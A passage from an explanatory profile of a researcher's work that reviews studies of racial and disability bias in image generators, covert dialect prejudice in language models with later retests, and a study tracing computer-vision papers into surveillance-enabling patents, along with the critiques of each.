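Telling the model to avoid the stereotype sometimes worked. Adding "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers more varied, but had little effect on those of terrorists. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin, some with blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or a run-down building. Asking for a wealthy African man put him in a suit but didn't change the house. Google's image search found an African man in front of an ornate house, so suitable pictures existed on the web.

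The researchers also tried DALL·E, to which OpenAI had added safeguards against bias. The safeguards helped with occupations, producing people of varied skin tones and genders. But when the prompt was "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to somebody else. When "disabled" was replaced with "blonde", the woman was shown leading. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples and did not count how often such requests failed, so the examples show only that a clear instruction could fail.

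Part of the difficulty may lie in how these models process a sentence. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues examined models that largely ignore word order, and so can confuse a dog chasing a cat with a cat chasing a dog. A follow-up, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), traces this weakness to how the model matches words to images, not to how it handles either one alone. The weakness can't fully explain the difficulty, since "blonde" and "disabled" stood in the same place in the sentence.

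Both image generators have long had successors, and the figures describe the versions of 2022.

### Judging people by dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), published in *Nature*, examined whether language models treat speakers of African American English differently when nobody mentions race. Linguists associate this dialect with the descendants of enslaved African Americans in the United States. It has its own grammar, such as an unchanging "be" for things that happen regularly. Valentin Hofmann of the Allen Institute for AI led the study and wrote it with Kalluri, Jurafsky and the University of Chicago's Sharese King.

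They adapted an old experiment from sociolinguistics, the matched guise test, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. For the language models they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model found various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The score for a word $x$ is

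$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x\mid v(t_s^i))}$$

where $t_a^i$ and $t_s^i$ are the two versions of tweet $i$, $v$ is the prompt around them and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Equal probabilities give zero, and a negative score means that the word goes more with standard English.

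They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In the job test, the models associated the dialect with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with professor, psychologist and economist.

The researchers also staged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differ in content as well as dialect, though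 Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain the results.

Their most quoted claim is that these stereotypes are more negative than any that experimenters have ever recorded in humans, going back to 1933. The comparison is loose because the human studies asked people openly about African Americans as a named group, whereas the models reacted to tweets. The people surveyed in 1933 may have had hidden attitudes that were worse than the ones they admitted to.

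### Why training removed one kind of racism and left the other

When the prompts did name race, most of the models linked African Americans with very positive words. Hofmann and colleagues traced this in part to human feedback, training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The score for words linked to the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

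Their explanation is that people can only correct what they notice. Raters recognize an insult to a racial group and mark it down, and developers filter such text out of the training data. But the common sets of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat two dialects equally. Raters never see an answer that expresses a slightly lower opinion of someone who writes "they be", so they can't reject it, and the model keeps the associations it learned from the web.

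*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often score text in the dialect lower than other text. Training on such feedback could therefore increase covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues say in their discussion that models trained on feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 found no significant increase. The gap between covert and overt prejudice clearly grew, because overt prejudice lessened. But in *Aligning to What?* (2025), which uses the same probing method, every model was also negative about African Americans when the prompt named them.

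### Retests on newer models

All five models in the *Nature* study are now out of date, but several groups have repeated the test on later ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, and asked for ratings on 12 traits. All three models still favoured standard English. Most differences were small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but they grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average increase was 52%.

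Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the side-by-side gap even larger. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the 2024 study, but in that study Hofmann and colleagues named a race, not a dialect. A model could have learned to describe Black people favorably while still treating their dialect as bad English.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models with openly available weights on housing decisions in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. Negative words were about 17% more likely after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. The effect had the same direction in all ten models when the person was a possible roommate and in nine when the person was a possible neighbour. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or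 liking blue, and the effect of dialect was only modestly larger than the effect of this swap. Both "clean" and "dirty" became more likely, which is hard to describe as a simple stereotype.

Neither group tested the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains in them. It may depend on the developer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six newer models all assigned a higher probability to continuations in standard English, even when the text before them was in African American English. But when the models had to choose between two continuations of such a text, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose African American English 63% of the time.

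## Computer vision and surveillance, and her present work (2023 to 2026)

The values study did not address how machine-learning research is later used. Kalluri, Agnew and Birhane took up that question for computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Myra Cheng of Stanford, Kentrell Owens of the University of Washington and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI joined them, and all six contributed equally. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced three decades of research papers to the patents that cite them. *Nature* published the final version in June 2025 as "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology".

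### Following papers into patents

Companies and police forces rarely reveal how their surveillance systems work, so it is hard to trace a piece of research into a product. But patents are public, and they cite research. The team collected more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential venue, and found more than 23,000 patents that cite at least one of them. They identified these patents using an existing citation database. Over 99% of the citations it records are real, but it includes only about 78% of those that exist, so the team missed some patents.

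For a close look, they used content analysis, as in the values study. They randomly drew 100 pairs, each made up of a paper from the years 2010 to 2020 and one of its downstream patents, and read all 200 documents, including the figures. Each document received the most specific label that fitted:

| What the technology targets | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces and eyes | 35% | 27% |
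| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents. Springer Nature's press release for the published version, which appears in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, gave the same figures. The preprint's headline figure was 90% for papers and patents together, but its counts come to 176 of 200 documents, or 88%. Bodies and body parts alone account for 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents.

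The categories are broad. One paper counts as targeting human spaces because it splits scenes into objects and its example picture shows an office. Another is about finding images from a hand-drawn sketch, for instance of somebody's clothing, and counts as targeting personal data.

The readers also found no guarantee in any of the 200 documents that data would stay under the control of the person it describes. Few researchers mention the matter in their papers, so this finding mostly reflects that omission. Some patent applicants were much more explicit about control, and one suggested using the technology in automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico.

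### The word list and the fivefold rise

The team could not read 23,000 patents this closely, so they drew up a list of 57 words and phrases from the documents they had read. The list includes "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "street", "purchase" and "friend". They called a downstream patent a surveillance patent if its text contained at least one of these terms. To check the list, they looked at ten random patents for each term and dropped unreliable terms such as "store", which usually referred to storing data. More than 11,000 patents qualified, about half of the total.

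The *Nature* version uses the term "surveillance-enabling patents", as quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). This is a better name, because the presence of a word can at most suggest what a technology makes possible.

The best-known result is that the number of papers cited by such patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The preprint has the numbers needed to work this out. Patents cited 664 of the papers from the 1990s, and for 50% of these, or 332, at least one citing patent was a surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the figures are 2,327 papers and 79%, or about 1,838. That is a rise of about 5.5 times:

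$$\frac{0.79\times 2327}{0.50\times 664}\approx\frac{1838}{332}\approx 5.5$$

The team studied eight years of the conference from each decade. It left out 2018 and 2019 because a patent typically appears three or four years after the paper it cites.

Most of the rise comes from growth in patenting. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50%, the number would still have risen 3.5 times because patents cited so many more papers. The increase in share from 50% to 79% accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.6. This increase is more interesting because it suggests that the uses of the research changed as well as the amount.

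These percentages apply only to CVPR papers that a patent has cited. The team also drew the 100 papers it read closely from that group. Research that never leads to a patent may be quite different, and the team did not read a sample of it.

The counting method also pushes the share up. A paper counts as surveillance-related if any one of its downstream patents contains a listed word. If each patent independently had a 50% chance of containing one, a paper with five patents would have a 97% chance of counting. A paper cited by many patents will therefore nearly always count, even if most of those patents have nothing to do with surveillance. This would exaggerate the rise if patents cite newer papers more often, but older papers have had longer to collect citations, which would make the rise look smaller.

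A comparison of paper titles also gives some evidence of a shift, without relying on patents or the word list. Kalluri and colleagues found that words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles from the 1990s, while "semantic", "action" and "person" were typical of those from the 2010s.

### A few institutions or the whole field?

According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane now works, the institutions that produced the most surveillance-linked research were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The leading countries were the United States, China and the United Kingdom. These institutions and countries also publish a lot of computer vision research overall, which partly explains their high rank.

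In the preprint, Kalluri and colleagues examined every institution, country and subfield with at least ten papers cited in patents. Surveillance patents cited the majority of those papers for 74% of institutions, 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. These subfields included face detection, but also general topics such as background subtraction, which separates moving things from a fixed scene. The generous counting rule makes a majority fairly easy to reach. Even so, the results make it unlikely that surveillance companies use work from only a few specialized laboratories.

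### People as "objects"

The team also found that researchers and patent applicants often include people under the word "object". In one patent, the applicants refer to "objects such as people and vehicles". In one paper, the researchers write only about classifying objects, but tiny print in the first figure shows that their classes include "person" and "person sitting", so anyone searching the text for work on people would miss the paper.

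In an interview for 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Cheng called the habit dehumanizing. Kalluri said in the same article that it was intentional, and that the team had learned from patent lawyers of an effort to establish in law that "object" could mean a human.

Researchers can call people "objects" without trying to hide surveillance. The same program can often find people, dogs and cars, so they need a word for all three, and a broad word lets a patent cover more uses. Kalluri and colleagues give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common the most misleading cases are. They seem right, though, that whatever the motive, a researcher who works on "objects" can easily avoid thinking about what happens when the object is a person.

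### Is detecting a pedestrian surveillance?

A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. The study counts this as targeting human bodies, and "pedestrian" is on its word list. The preprint's definition of surveillance includes such detection because it covers any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people. Many scholars use a narrower definition. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, follow one that requires actual or potential harm, coercion or control, which excludes braking for a pedestrian.

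Soldaini answered this objection in the *404 Media* interview. He said the car still collects images of people who never agreed to it, and that police have asked for footage from self-driving cars to use as evidence. This is a good reply about cars that keep their footage, but a car that deleted each image after a few seconds would detect pedestrians just as well and give the police almost nothing. The danger he describes depends on who stores the data and who can get it, and the percentages for human data don't measure either.

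Kalluri and her co-authors also have a reply to people who say that bad actors misuse innocent research. They counted uses that researchers and patent applicants report themselves, so nobody can call those uses unforeseen. This reply works well for the documents they read. It is weaker for the link between a paper and a patent, because the applicant's plans don't show what the researchers intended. It also doesn't apply to the word list, since a patent can contain a word without proposing any use connected with it.

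The word search can produce false matches, such as "hand" in "on the other hand" or "office" in a mention of the patent office. Checking ten patents per word would miss many such problems. If a word misleads in one patent out of ten, a random sample of ten will show no error about 35% of the time. Small error rates also add up across 57 words. But half of the patents contained none of the words, so the list does not flag everything. For a small number of patents, the program could search only the abstract, so it will have missed some words in those patents. The authors think their figures may be a lower bound, but it's hard to be confident of that with errors in both directions.

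A patent also doesn't mean that a product is in use. Applicants list a wide range of possible uses, many inventions never reach the market, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. The study shows that people with a commercial interest saw surveillance uses for the research, but it can't show how many cameras use it.

### Why another count found 5.5%

Before the preprint, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had measured the same field and found far less surveillance. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, they used a language model to identify the tasks in about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six tasks as surveillance: recognizing faces, recognizing actions, recognizing emotions, matching a person across images, counting crowds,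 and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, addressed at least one of these tasks, and the share hardly changed over the five years.

Most of the gap between 5.5% and 90% comes from how the two studies count general-purpose research. Acharya and colleagues left out tasks such as object detection because those tasks have many other uses, and they call their count conservative. Common general-purpose tasks appeared in roughly half of the papers from 2019. Kalluri and colleagues count a general method if its authors show it working on people. They also looked only at papers from one leading conference that were cited in patents.

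Both choices are valid, but the two figures measure different things. About one paper in twenty is specifically about recognizing or tracking people, while most of the papers that patents cite contain methods that can be used for it. A better object detector improves both street camera networks and warehouse robots, and counting papers can't show how much it contributes to each.

Countries also rank differently depending on the measure. China leads by a wide margin in Acharya and colleagues' count of surveillance papers, with over a third of the total, while the United States leads among CVPR papers cited in surveillance patents.

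### How people received the study

In a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski agreed with its conclusion and wrote that its map reveals "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications" by the military, police and companies. The paper's close reading includes examples of such uses, but its word list can't separate them from other uses, since a patent for recommending shoes and a patent for tracking prisoners each count once.

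Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Scimex wrote in its full headline that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people", which even the study's broad definition does not support. The Week gave the impression that most of some 43,000 documents enable the targeting of human bodies, but that finding comes from the 200 the team read. Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the study.

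Birhane said she hoped the findings would give activists evidence to demand change. She also suggested that researchers could refuse to work on surveillance projects, protest against them together, or move to studying the ethics of their field. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall coming across the study in their first month as graduate students, when the news was full of reports about military uses of computer vision. All three were working on improving AI, and they began to ask whether their research would help oppressive governments.

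When they raised this with senior researchers, the researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same tools, and some warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area. Nobody could tell the three how to resist the usual research agenda without losing credibility. They eventually found a more sympathetic group at Stanford's education school. Their account is candid, but it comes from three people who already cared about these issues, so it doesn't show whether the study changed many minds in the field.

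Garcia and Katirai cite the study and look for the same connection among conference sponsors. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found military ties for 136 of them and surveillance ties for another 70, together 44% of the total. About a third of these sponsors did not advertise their ties. The figure doesn't rely on patents or a word list, but a large company counts in full even if surveillance is a tiny part of its business. Garcia and Katirai also say that their data can't establish that sponsorship causes any particular use.

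One of Garcia and Katirai's cases closely resembles the face recognition example in Kalluri's 2020 essay. In 2020 a workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision ran a contest with 151 participants to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face recognition, "for the good of society". AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company whose systems operate in the occupied Palestinian territories, provided the prize money. Garcia and Katirai say its main clients include the Israeli authorities. Reducing a system's errors on darker faces makes it fairer by the usual tests, and also better at tracking Palestinians.

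In their other, contrasting case, NATO has funded research on finding buried landmines with drones and imaging. An army could use the same methods to clear a path for an attack, but civilians made up 90% of the people killed or injured by landmines in 2024. Military sponsorship is a reason to examine a project closely, but sometimes the project is worthwhile.

### Her doctorate and present work

Kalluri has a PhD in computer science from Stanford, according to her Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships biography, which gives no date or thesis title. The only job it lists is her earlier visit to Madrid, so it is unclear where she works now. No publication or talk of hers from 2026 was found. Her own list, *Highlighted publications*, stops in 2023 and still lists the surveillance study as under review.

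According to her biography, Kalluri disputes the picture of AI as neutral or impossible to understand. In her view, AI currently serves projects that are mostly "power-centralizing, neocolonial, and surveillant", and she intends her "maps" to make this clear to the communities AI affects. The MacArthur Foundation, among others, has supported her.

In 2021 Kalluri spoke on a panel about marginalized communities at CVPR, the conference whose papers she would later analyse, and took part in a course on abolition at City College of San Francisco. She also appeared on a podcast from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY. In 2023 she gave a talk called "Does ChatGPT have politics?" to a Stanford class on language technology. Most of the audiences on her list of talks were students and researchers. The City College course and the podcasts probably came closest to the public she wants to reach.

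Open Philanthropy funded her as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but none of the titles on her list concerns AI safety or human extinction.
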